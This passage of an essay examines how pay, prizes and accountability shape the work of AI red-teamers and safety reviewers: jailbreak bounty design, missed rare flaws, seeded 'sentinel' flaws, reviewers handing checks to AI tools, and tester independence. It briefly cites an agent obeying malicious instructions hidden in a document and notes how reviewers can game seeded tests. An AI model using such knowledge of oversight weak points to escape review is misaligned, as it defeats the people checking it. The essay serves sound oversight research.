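If somebody wins under the new terms, it will be hard to tell whether the larger prize helped, because OpenAI also changed the models and the length of the programme. The earlier versions aren't directly comparable either. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of clearing each question would clear five in a row 33% of the time, but ten in a row only 11% of the time. However, the later model may have had stronger safeguards.

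The 2025 and April 2026 terms promised the full prize only to the first person to succeed. Suppose 50 people enter and each has a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. There's a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, so a $25,000 prize is worth an average of only about $318 to each entrant. For someone who spends 40 hours on it, that's about $8 an hour. People may also enter for reputation or because they care about the risk.

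Suppose the developer doubles the prize. If 50 equally skilled people join the original 50, the chance that someone succeeds rises to 87%. It also rises to 87% if nobody joins but the original entrants work hard enough to raise each person's chance from 2% to 4%. A developer that records only whether somebody won can't tell these responses apart, so it needs to know how many people took part and how long they worked. Without those figures, an unclaimed prize is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the safeguards were strong or that few capable people tried.

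A prize for the first success also gives people little reason to look for a second, different jailbreak after someone has won. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Anthropic bounties that avoid this problem. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024, and up to $25,000 in May 2025, for each new universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers to harmful questions. This design comes close to Walter's recommendation, since a finding must first be harmful enough and then be new. Red-teamers don't have to maximise two scores at once, although they still have to guess what others have already found.

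The biology prizes also restrict who can enter. According to the forum post, both OpenAI and Anthropic require applicants to have relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These requirements should exclude many people who would contribute little, but they also shut out talented people without a track record. The post suggests letting newcomers demonstrate their skill in a trial environment with no sensitive information, which would test directly for the ability the developer needs.

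Bounties also influence what red-teamers look for by excluding some kinds of flaw. OpenAI's broader safety bounty mostly covers AI agents that cause material harm, such as an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. It excludes cases where a model merely produces forbidden content. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products but also excludes forbidden content. Red-teamers who want to earn money from these programmes will therefore concentrate on agents and data leaks, even if they would be better at getting models to produce forbidden content.

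When OpenAI announced the safety bounty, it also said that a failure must be reproducible at least half the time. This makes reports easier to verify, but it encourages people to spend time making one failure reliable instead of looking for others. It may also discourage them from reporting rarer failures. A failure that occurs on 10% of attempts would miss the threshold, but someone who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. The detailed rules make an exception for high-impact failures if the researcher can show they aren't flukes.

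When the post appeared, OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six flaws, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post suggests this may be because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, too few people know about the programme, or the company is strict about what it pays for. According to the post, robustness is the most likely explanation. But OpenAI hasn't published which reports it rejected or why, so outsiders can't check this.

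The secrecy may itself weaken the incentive. A researcher who thinks there's only a 50% chance that a company will accept a valid report should value a $20,000 reward at $10,000. Publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, as the post recommends, could therefore motivate people at little cost.

AI tools are now changing how many flaws a bounty programme learns about for a given reward. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid out a record sum of more than $17 million across its bounty programmes in 2025. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that Google expected to pay more in total that year, although payments for individual flaws might fall. It also described a surge of reports produced with AI tools that had overwhelmed some organisations. The Internet Bug Bounty had stopped accepting new reports.

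Wang and colleagues' data come from before AI tools for finding flaws were widely available. If such a tool can find a simple flaw in minutes, a reward that used to get a day of someone's attention may now bring in dozens of reports, all of which someone has to check. A rise in findings would then reflect easier searching rather than more effort by red-teamers.

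## Why rare flaws make careful review expensive to pay for

Unlike red-teamers, safety reviewers have to judge whatever items they receive, and as AI systems improve, fewer of those items contain a flaw. People tend to miss things they rarely see, and a reward for catching flaws is also worth less to a reviewer who rarely encounters them.

### Missing what is rarely there

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

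Some professional searches involve even rarer targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Training doesn't remove the effect, since experimenters have also found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

There are at least three explanations, with different implications for pay. The most common is that people raise their threshold for flagging, which is also the best response under the formula for β. According to Caruso and colleagues, earlier research consistently finds that the threshold rises while sensitivity stays about the same.

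Feedback seems to strengthen this shift, perhaps because people keep hearing that they were right to report nothing. In studies of road hazards and of abnormal blood cells, the shift appeared only when people received feedback. Safety reviewers get little feedback, so they may be less prone to this shift.

Another explanation is that people stop looking too soon. They decide more quickly that no target is present, and eye-tracking studies show that they look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes this explanation for moving displays.

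The third explanation is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The effect appeared even though nobody received feedback.

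But mind wandering can't be the whole explanation. People whose minds had wandered took longer to decide that no T was present, whereas people in the low-prevalence group generally decided faster. The researchers also relied on people to report their own lapses.

Rewarding reviewers for the flaws they catch could lead them to flag more doubtful items or to keep reading. It's less clear that a reward every few weeks would keep their minds from wandering in between, and shorter sessions might help more.

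### The smallest reward that makes care worthwhile

The second problem would arise even if reviewers never got bored. Suppose that checking an item carefully costs a reviewer k in time and effort, and raises their catch rate by Δ (delta). If a share q of the items contain a flaw, care produces an extra catch with probability qΔ. A reward of R for each catch therefore adds qΔR to the reviewer's expected pay. Care is worthwhile only if this covers its cost, so the reward must be at least

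R = k / (qΔ)

Suppose a reviewer catches 10% of flaws by skimming and 70% by checking carefully, so Δ is 0.6, and careful checking costs 50 cents an item. For careful checking to be worthwhile, the reward for a catch has to be at least $8.33 when 10% of items are flawed, $83 when 1% are, and $833 when 0.1% are.

In the earlier model of how long a reviewer keeps looking, every answer contained a flaw. If only one in ten did, the $30 reward would be worth at most $3 an answer, too little to get the reviewer to check at all.

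The formula also gives the labour cost of each extra catch. At a flaw rate of 0.1%, checking 1,000 items carefully costs $500 and catches an average of 0.6 more flaws than skimming, or $833 per extra flaw caught. No pay rule can reduce this cost. An employer should therefore first decide whether catching one more flaw is worth $833, and let reviewers skim if it isn't.

Reviewers also act on their own estimate of the flaw rate, which may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' misjudgements of an AI's ability affect where they put their effort. If reviewers think flaws are ten times rarer than they really are, even an $833 reward will seem ten times too small.

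### Who gets the reward, and how often

The formula gives the size of the reward, but the employer's total spending depends on how often it pays. One option is to pay for every item that is correct after review, whether the reviewer fixed it or it was fine to begin with. Another is to pay only for catches. Both rules need the same reward to make care worthwhile, but they have very different costs:

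| Flaw rate | Reward needed | Average pay per item, if every correct final item earns the reward | Average pay per item, if only catches earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.33 | $8.08 | $0.58 |
| 1% | $83.33 | $83.08 | $0.58 |
| 0.1% | $833.33 | $833.08 | $0.58 |

At a flaw rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who skims still ends up with a correct item 99.91% of the time. Under the first rule, the employer pays the skimmer an average of $832.58 an item and the careful reviewer $833.08, so it spends over $800 an item to give reviewers a 50-cent incentive to be careful.

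Paying for catches avoids this because the employer pays the $833 on only 7 items in every 10,000. Average pay doesn't rise as flaws become rarer, because the smaller number of catches exactly offsets the larger reward.

The reviewer's income becomes much less predictable, though. Someone who carefully checks 2,000 items a month at a flaw rate of 0.1% would catch 1.4 flaws on average and earn about $1,170. About one month in four, they would catch none and earn nothing for $1,000 worth of effort. Most people would want extra pay to accept that risk.

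Large rewards also make verification more important. If the person checking reports wrongly rejects a quarter of the real flaws that reviewers report, the reward has to rise from $833 to $1,111 to compensate. A penalty for false alarms also matters more when a lucky guess can earn $833.

A penalty of $833 for each miss would give the reviewer the same reason to be careful. At a flaw rate of 0.1%, a careful reviewer would miss 3 flaws in 10,000 items and lose an average of 25 cents an item in penalties. Basic pay of 75 cents an item would cover that loss and the effort of checking. But the penalty for a single miss would equal the basic pay for 1,111 items. The penalty would also have to be ten times larger if only one miss in ten were discovered.

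Many reviewers couldn't pay such a penalty. Economic models often assume that a worker's pay can't fall below zero, which is called limited liability. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) makes this assumption in a model of how AI affects jobs. If the most a reviewer can lose is the 75 cents for the item they got wrong, care costs them 50 cents per item and saves them less than a twentieth of a cent on average.

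### The contracting paradox and incentive collapse

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school described a similar problem in 2025, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox. They considered AI tools that fail rarely and unpredictably, and people who find it tiring to check output that is almost always right. The pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm might then sensibly delay adopting a better AI, use it without human oversight, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. It might do so even if an excellent AI with an attentive reviewer would give the best results.

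Careful review costs more when failures are unpredictable. Suppose 0.1% of items are flawed overall, but all the flaws are in an identifiable 5%, such as answers about drug doses. The flaw rate among those items is 2%, so a reward of about $42 is enough, and reviewers can skip the other 95%. Bastani and Cachon therefore favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) set out to prove a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an AI gives a wrong output with probability p. A reviewer who makes no effort submits the AI's output unchanged, so p corresponds to the flaw rate. More effort makes a reviewer more likely to correct an error, and reviewers never make a correct output wrong. Pay can't be negative, and it depends only on which final outputs are correct.

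If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, and reviewers don't mind risk, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. The table's column for correct final items is an example. Yin and colleagues say that Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case of this.

Yin and colleagues also consider every other pay rule under which an extra correct output never reduces pay. For reviewers who don't mind risk, they find that average pay must still grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), where p is the error rate. This requirement is much weaker, because when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p becomes 100 times larger but log(1/p) only triples.

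Spot checks don't solve the problem. The AI is probably right about a randomly chosen item, so a reviewer who skims will pass nearly all the checks.

The more general result is limited because its proof requires a single pay rule to keep reviewers working at every possible error rate. An employer who knows roughly how rare flaws are can adapt the rule to that rate instead. At a flaw rate of 0.1%, it could pay a bonus of about $1,500 for every batch of 1,000 items with no errors left in it. A careful reviewer would earn the bonus 74% of the time and a skimmer 41% of the time, a difference just large enough to cover the $500 cost of care. Average pay would be about $1.11 an item instead of $833.

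The batch bonus also has serious drawbacks. About a quarter of the time, a careful reviewer would earn nothing for reviewing 1,000 items, and the batches would have to get longer as flaws became rarer. Someone would also have to do the reviewer's job again to find out whether all 1,000 final items were right.

Neither of these results applies to a reward per catch, because that reward depends on whether the AI was initially wrong as well as on the final answer. Rare flaws make spending soar when pay is based on accuracy. With a reward per catch, the employer's main difficulty is instead that real catches are too infrequent to give reviewers a steady income.

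### Seeded flaws as a source of steady rewards

An employer can give reviewers more reason to check by placing known flaws among the real items, so that reviewers catch flaws more often. The employer can also use these seeded flaws to measure how well reviewers are doing.

Suppose the natural flaw rate is 0.1% and the employer seeds flaws into 5% of all items, so that about 5.1% are flawed. If reviewers can't tell seeded flaws from natural ones and every catch earns the same reward, the reward needed per catch falls from $833 to about $16. A careful reviewer with 2,000 items a month makes about 71 catches instead of 1.4, so their income is much steadier. The employer also knows in advance that nearly all of these catches are genuine.

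Seeding doesn't make careful work cheaper. Average pay is still about 58 cents an item, and reviewers have to check about 53 seeded items for every 1,000 real ones. The employer also has to pay someone to create the seeds.

Yin and colleagues propose a scheme of this kind, which they call sentinel auditing. It works as follows:

1. For each item, the employer decides at random, with a fixed probability, whether to make it a sentinel.
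2. If the item is a sentinel, the employer shows the reviewer a wrong AI output for which it already knows the right answer. Otherwise, the reviewer sees the AI's usual output.
3. The reviewer knows the probability and the bonus, but not which items are sentinels. They decide how carefully to check and then submit an answer.
4. The employer pays a fixed fee for every item and a bonus for each sentinel that the reviewer gets right.
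5. The employer removes the sentinels from the results and adjusts the remaining data for the errors that reviewers probably missed.

The reviewer's reason to check now depends on how common sentinels are, not on how often the AI fails. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of catching an error equals the share of sentinels times the bonus, with the bonus measured in units where perfect checking costs half a unit. With 10% sentinels and a bonus of 8, reviewers catch 80% of the AI's errors, whether one in ten outputs contains an error or one in ten thousand.

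Yin and colleagues reported that, in simulations, the scheme cut the cost of equally precise estimates by about 80% with opinion-survey data and 70% with protein data. The simulated reviewers chose their effort by the model's own formula, so these savings depend on real people behaving similarly. The scheme still beat the alternatives on the survey data when the simulated reviewers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly to the bonus as the employer expected.

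Airports have used seeded flaws for years. The Threat Image Projection system, which many countries require, adds a fake image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). They therefore risk a record of poor performance and extra training rather than a lost bonus. The system shows that seeding is practical on a large scale, but airports have mainly used it for training and monitoring, so it doesn't test seeding combined with pay.

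Seeded targets may also help without pay, by making people expect more targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including working in pairs and slowing people down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and that they also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets through the session instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Each student also did a session with 50 extra displays followed by feedback. For about half the students, those displays all contained a T and appeared at random times. The others saw them in a single burst, with a T in half of them. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.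 A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

The medical evidence is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people examine each scan. Double screening is a demanding comparison, so test cases might still be better than nothing. But an employer who can afford either should consider paying for a second reviewer.

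### Seeds that don't resemble real flaws

Seeds may direct reviewers' attention to the wrong things. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, people searched for both a T and an O, one of which appeared more often in the extra displays. The benefit for each target depended on how often it had appeared there. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that people had learned to look towards objects resembling the frequent target rather than to inspect more objects overall.

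A safety reviewer who sees many seeded answers with wrong dates may likewise get better at checking dates but still miss subtly dangerous medical advice. The rewards would reinforce this focus on dates, since the reviewer would earn most of the money by catching wrong ones.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds, perhaps because the person who writes them always changes a number in the first paragraph. If reviewers can spot four out of five seeds at a glance, only about 1.1% of the remaining items contain a flaw, seeded or not. The reward needed to make careful checking worthwhile then rises from $16 to about $73.

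If the employer keeps paying $16, the reviewer's best response is to collect the easy rewards and skim the rest, catching 82% of the seeds but only 10% of the real flaws. The employer would see a high catch rate on its own tests and have little reason to suspect a problem.

Yin and colleagues suggest making seeds from errors that the AI made and people later corrected. These errors look natural, but there may be few of them, and long-serving reviewers may remember some. The employer can also alter correct outputs, which is easier to do in large numbers but more likely to leave a recognisable pattern. Mixing the two makes seeds harder to spot without using up the past errors.

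Seeds, the items with planted flaws, can encourage careful review even when they are imperfectly disguised, as long as reviewers suspect that any ordinary item might be one. In a proofreading task, for example, a planted mistake may be unusually easy to correct, but the reviewer still has to read the text to find it. The incentive disappears completely only if reviewers can identify every seed before they start checking.

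### Reviewers who hand the checking to an AI

A reviewer can also collect rewards by asking an AI to do the checking. Suppose an AI checker costs 2 cents an item and catches 50% of flaws, compared with 70% for a careful person at 50 cents. Checking carefully in person then adds only 20 percentage points to the catch rate and costs 48 cents more. The reward needed to make the reviewer check in person rises from $16 to about $47 with 5% seeding, and would be $2,400 without seeding.

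Fahn and colleagues describe the same problem for jobs in general. They assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but helps less with especially careful work. Employers then have to pay more to get careful work, and some may accept less careful work instead. In this example, the employer could itself run the AI checker for 2 cents an item, then decide whether it is worth paying a person to catch more flaws.

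The change from careful checking to none can also be sudden. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves or give it to an AI, with or without checking the result. Even a tiny difference in how well workers can spot AI errors may move them from one option to another. As AI tools gradually improve, some reviewers might therefore stop checking altogether with little warning to their employer.

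Academic peer reviewers face a similar temptation, because an editor may find it hard to tell whether a plausible report came from a careful reading. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models reviewers who start to submit AI-written reports once these become convincing enough. In the model, more people then agree to review, but a smaller share of them read the paper. Hakobyan cites an earlier estimate that a meaningful fraction of reviews at AI conferences show signs of AI writing. The same earlier research found that reviewers who used AI engaged less with authors' replies, which fits the model but doesn't prove that those reviewers skipped the reading.

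Seeded flaws can discourage reviewers from delegating to an AI checker if the checker tends to miss them. If the checker caught none of the seeds and a careful person caught 60%, a reward of about $16 per seed would again be enough to make it worthwhile for reviewers to check the work themselves. The employer would have to test its seeds against the AI tools that reviewers are likely to use, and replace the seeds as those tools improve.

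## Accountability, liability and who pays the reviewer

Reviewers and red-teamers on fixed pay can still have a lot to lose. A reviewer may have to defend a verdict to a manager, or take the blame if a flaw gets through. An outside tester may need next year's work from the company whose model they have just criticised. These pressures can change how carefully people check a model and what they are willing to report.

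### Having to justify a verdict

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that you will have to justify a judgement to somebody. Accountability can reduce errors of judgement, have no effect on them, or make them worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews an extensive literature on when each of these happens. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists studies in which accountable people gave better calibrated probabilities and took contrary evidence more seriously, but also stuck with failing investments for longer and were more distracted by uninformative details.

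The effect of accountability depends largely on whether people know what their audience wants to hear and whether they have already committed themselves. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested both with 325 people, who gave their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to explain them to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and others afterwards.

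The results supported all three predictions. People who knew the listener's views moved towards those views. People who didn't know them, and hadn't yet taken a position, thought about the issues in a more complex way and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already taken a position put most of their effort into defending it.

The first group may not have changed their minds. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and return to their own when the audience has gone.

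Political opinions can't be scored for accuracy, so this experiment can't show that more complex thinking was more accurate. It does suggest how an employer could create the wrong kind of accountability. A reviewer who must explain each verdict to a product manager who wants to release the model on Friday can guess which verdict the manager wants. If the form also asks for the verdict before the reasons, the reviewer will probably use the reasons to defend the verdict. It would be better to tell reviewers before they start that someone with no known stake in the answer will question them, and to have them write down the evidence on both sides before they decide.

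In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always make them emphasise the most accurate information, and it could also make them favour information that was acceptable to the people they answered to.

### Answering for the result or for the method

Employers can hold reviewers accountable for whether their verdicts were right (outcome accountability) or for how they reached them (process accountability). The first could mean judging a reviewer by the flaws that surface later, and the second by whether the reviewer opened every source an answer cites.

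Laboratory experiments have mostly favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that it has made people search more thoroughly and give better calibrated probabilities. One explanation is that people feel safer if a sound method will protect them from blame. Another is that telling people to be right doesn't tell them how. However, in one study the paper reviews, outcome accountability improved performance on tasks that required people to judge a pattern as a whole, though it hurt performance on simple analytical tasks.

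Patil and colleagues also doubt that these experiments resemble real workplaces. The process groups usually had to guess what the experimenters would consider a good method, so they had reason to think of every possible objection. An employee with an official checklist can simply follow it, even if it's a bad one. The process groups also tended to expect an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel respected, while some outcome groups were offered only money. The wording could matter too, since "we ask that you explain" sounds friendlier than "you will be required to explain".

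A much longer experiment found the opposite. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament to outcome accountability, process accountability or an equal mixture of the two. Over ten months, the forecasters estimated the chances of up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a given date. Everyone had the same 90-minute training, and some worked alone while others worked in teams.

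The outcome group's score depended only on accuracy. Half of the process score came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful each written justification was and how well it applied the training. The other half came from behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years: how often people updated their forecasts, and how many links they put in their justifications, news stories they opened and comments they wrote. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which measures it used.

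Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Someone who always says 50% on a question with two possible answers scores 0.5. The table shows the score of each group's average forecast and how often people who read a justification changed their own forecast.

| | Outcome | Mixture | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.277 | 0.297 | 0.330 |
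| Same score as always giving the right answer of two this chance | 63% | 61% | 59% |
| Readings that led someone to change a forecast | 8.2% | 9.9% | 10.6% |

The outcome group was more accurate, and its lead grew over the season. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups did about equally well on the early questions and differed only on later ones, so a one-day experiment would have missed the difference. The evidence is weaker for individuals than for group averages. Over the whole season, the difference between individuals in the two groups was barely significant on the Brier score and not significant on a second measure of error.

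Process accountability did make people's reasoning more useful to others. The process group's justifications persuaded more readers to change their forecasts, and readers who changed a forecast became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group had written the justification. The group accountable for both process and outcome kept most of this advantage, and its individual forecasters were about as accurate as those in the outcome group. Combining the two seems a good model for safety review, where a colleague often has to act on what the reviewer writes.

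The process score also shows how a sensible measure can become a poor target. In all three groups, forecasters who reported more use of the recommended methods were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use those methods, was the least accurate. Similarly, careful safety reviewers may open more sources than careless ones, but if an employer rewards opening sources, reviewers may open more of them without reviewing more carefully.

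People can game outcome measures. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company Heinz who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments to produce a steady rise. Similarly, a reviewer judged on accuracy could volunteer for the easy items.

The experiment has a few weaknesses. The process group learned how each question turned out but didn't get detailed accuracy scores until the season ended, so the outcome group may have done better because of its feedback. Among people who worked alone, 86% of the outcome group stayed to the end, compared with 78% of the process group. Safety reviewers also usually get much less feedback than the outcome group did, so they would have much less to learn from.

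### Blame for missed flaws

Legal liability is a form of outcome accountability with much higher stakes, and it usually applies only after something has gone wrong. Intelligence analysis is a useful comparison, although analysts risk their careers and reputations rather than a lawsuit. Critics attacked the US agencies first for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for raising a false alarm about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. An analyst who resolves never to miss another threat becomes more likely to raise false alarms.

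Tetlock and Mellers argue that unless accountability changes how analysts think or what information they use, it can only move their thresholds and so change the mix of errors. They add that nobody knows how much analysts could improve, because nobody knows how close they already are to the best accuracy the evidence allows.

The forecasting tournament provides some evidence that accountability can do more than make people cautious, because the Brier score penalises excessive caution. If events each have a 10% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 10% every time will average a score of 0.18. One who says 40%, for fear of missing something, will average 0.36, which is twice as bad.

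In a side comparison, forecasters with outcome accountability scored 0.282 and those with no accountability scored 0.411 (lower is better). Less caution in the second group could explain such a large gap only if its forecasts were also badly calibrated. But Chang and colleagues concede that the groups weren't well matched, and the forecasters without accountability had neither training nor feedback. Training probably explains little of the gap, since untrained forecasters with outcome accountability did as well as trained ones. The forecasters also risked nothing worse than a low ranking. The case that liability would make safety reviewers more cautious is therefore stronger than the case that it would help them find more flaws.

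Liability is also a poor way to identify careless reviewers, because chance determines which misses become known. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 answers, 10 of them flawed. The careful reviewer misses 3 flaws and the careless one misses 9. If each missed flaw has a 2% chance of causing a public incident, the careful reviewer has about a 6% chance of causing at least one, and the careless reviewer about 17%. If an employer has equal numbers of each and fires anyone linked to an incident, it will keep about five out of six careless reviewers, and about a quarter of the people it fires will be careful.

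Careful people have reason to avoid a job like that, or to ask for more money. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point with a standard economic model, in which a worker's output is the sum of effort and luck. The more output depends on luck, the more workers prefer a fixed salary to pay based on results.

Those who stay can protect themselves by writing defensively. A tester who lists 200 possible concerns can later say that the report mentioned the one that mattered, even if the developer had no way to pick it out. This is worse than an ordinary fall in the threshold for flagging, because it makes the valid findings less useful.

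Liability for AI errors can also fall on someone other than the reviewer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false statement by its customer-service chatbot, a case that Gillespie and colleagues mention. Such rulings give companies a reason to look for flaws before customers find them, and to want proof that they looked. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that smaller companies may hire specialist testing firms partly because they worry about liability and regulation. A company that buys a test for this reason may care more about having a report than about its contents.

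### Finding a flaw and reporting it

So far, a catch has meant that the reviewer both noticed a flaw and reported it. But reviewers may not report the flaws they notice if doing so could hurt them. One tester might find 14 of 20 flaws and report 7, while another finds 7 and reports them all. Their reports look equally thorough, but extra time or training would help only the second tester much. The first needs to be able to report flaws without being penalized.

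In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Honest measurement errors would not cluster there, so training the auditors to use their equipment would probably have changed little.

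A two-year field experiment compared plants under this system with plants under a reformed one. The reform randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid them from a central pool, so a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Other inspectors back-checked the auditors by repeating some of their measurements. Later in the experiment, auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

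The reform made auditors report more truthfully, and they falsely passed a much smaller share of plants. The plants then reduced their pollution. This second effect matters for AI safety too, because a developer that expects an honest report has a reason to fix its model before it is tested.

Duflo and colleagues tested the parts of the reform together, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. The accuracy pay can't explain improvements that came before it began. Even if reports became even more accurate afterwards, that might be because auditors had more experience of the back-checks by then.

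There may not be a separate effect to find for each part, because the parts can depend on one another. Suppose a truthful report of high emissions costs an auditor $20,000 in expected future business, and taking a proper measurement costs $500. A back-check happens 10% of the time and leads to a $30,000 fine for a false reading, so the expected fine is $3,000. (These numbers are invented.)

| System | What the auditor saves by inventing a good reading | Expected fine | Best choice for a selfish auditor |
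|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays, no back-checks | $20,500 | $0 | Invent it |
| Plant chooses and pays, with back-checks | $20,500 | $3,000 | Invent it |
| Random assignment and central pay, no back-checks | $500 | $0 | Invent it |
| Random assignment and central pay, with back-checks | $500 | $3,000 | Measure and report honestly |

In this example, the two changes work only together. Independence removes the auditor's reason to please the plant, and back-checks give the auditor a reason to do the work. A regulator who copied only the cheaper half of the Gujarat reform could get no benefit.

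### Who chooses and pays the people who test AI

Much like a Gujarat plant, a developer that hires an outside firm to test its model can choose the firm and decide whether to hire it again. A legal duty to test doesn't change this if the law lets the developer choose the tester.

Red-teamers on a developer's own staff face other pressures. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft's research division, point out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming task, and that they may be unable to raise concerns in public without breaking company norms or a non-disclosure agreement. Any specialists in the social harms of AI on the team also work for the company and may have conflicting incentives. The essay draws on the researchers' earlier studies of AI work and doesn't count cases, so it describes where pressure could arise but not how often red-teamers give in to it.

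Outsiders aren't automatically freer, since someone who hopes to join a company has a reason not to embarrass it.

The comparison with Gujarat has limits, because developers often want to hear about flaws. A plant gains nothing from an honest reading that puts it over the limit, but a developer's business customers want chatbots that don't invent facts, and Gillespie and colleagues describe the financial and reputational incentives to make AI tools safe as enormous. The conflict of interest should be weakest for flaws that customers would notice, and strongest when a finding would delay an important release or when the harm would fall on people who aren't customers.

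The testers' work would also be harder to check. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but if a red-teamer reports finding nothing, a second red-teamer who also finds nothing hasn't confirmed much. Back-checks on AI testers would work best for specific claims, such as whether a reported attack succeeds or whether the tester ran the tests listed in the report.

Governments can also require developers to pass on what their red-teamers find. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to share the results of all their red-team safety tests. A rule like this makes it harder for developers to hide findings that red-teamers have written down. But it doesn't help when a red-teamer leaves a finding out, and it could lead a nervous developer to discourage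 written reports.

A reasonable objection to independent testing is that it can reveal fewer flaws to the developer than internal testing does. Insiders know how the system works and can often examine parts of it that the public never sees. Suppose an employee with full access finds 80 of a model's 100 flaws but feels able to report only half of them, while an outsider who has only the public chatbot finds 30 and reports them all. The developer learns about 40 flaws from the employee and 30 from the outsider.

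Tetlock and Mellers see a similar trade-off for intelligence agencies. Analysts who depend on politicians' approval may tell them what they want to hear, but those with the job security of tenured professors might write only for one another. An AI tester who never has to deal with developers could likewise spend months on flaws that nobody could exploit in the released product.

But a tester can have an employee's access without being paid by the developer. The Gujarat reform changed who chose and paid the auditors, who still inspected the plants. Similarly, a developer could let an outside tester work inside the company with an employee's access, for a fee from a central pool. If the tester also had an employee's skill, they could report close to 80 flaws in the example.

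Assigning testers at random requires several who can all do the job, and few people may be qualified to judge, say, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of those people may already work for a developer or hope to. A developer can also influence testers it doesn't pay if it controls what they see. A tester who expects a harsh report to lead to fewer permissions and slower answers next time still has a reason to soften it.

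## How experiments separate effort from difficulty

Suppose a company starts fining its reviewers for missed flaws, and their catch rate barely changes. The fine may have had no effect, or it may have made the reviewers work much longer but worry so much that they worked less effectively. To tell these apart, the company needs to know how many flaws the reviewers would have caught if they had worked the longer time without the fine.

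### A two-stage experiment

Researchers can estimate that number as follows:

1. They choose a fixed set of items for everyone to review, plant known flaws in some of them, and verify that the rest are sound.
2. They pay one set of reviewers a flat fee and randomly assign each reviewer a time per item. The catch rates at the different times trace a curve of accuracy against effort when stakes are low.
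3. They recruit more reviewers from the same pool and randomly assign them low or high stakes. These reviewers decide for themselves how long to spend on each item.
4. They use the curve to predict the catch rate from the time that each reviewer chose, and compare the average prediction with the actual catch rate.

Researchers can also assign checking steps instead of time, for example by allowing one, three or nine web searches per item.

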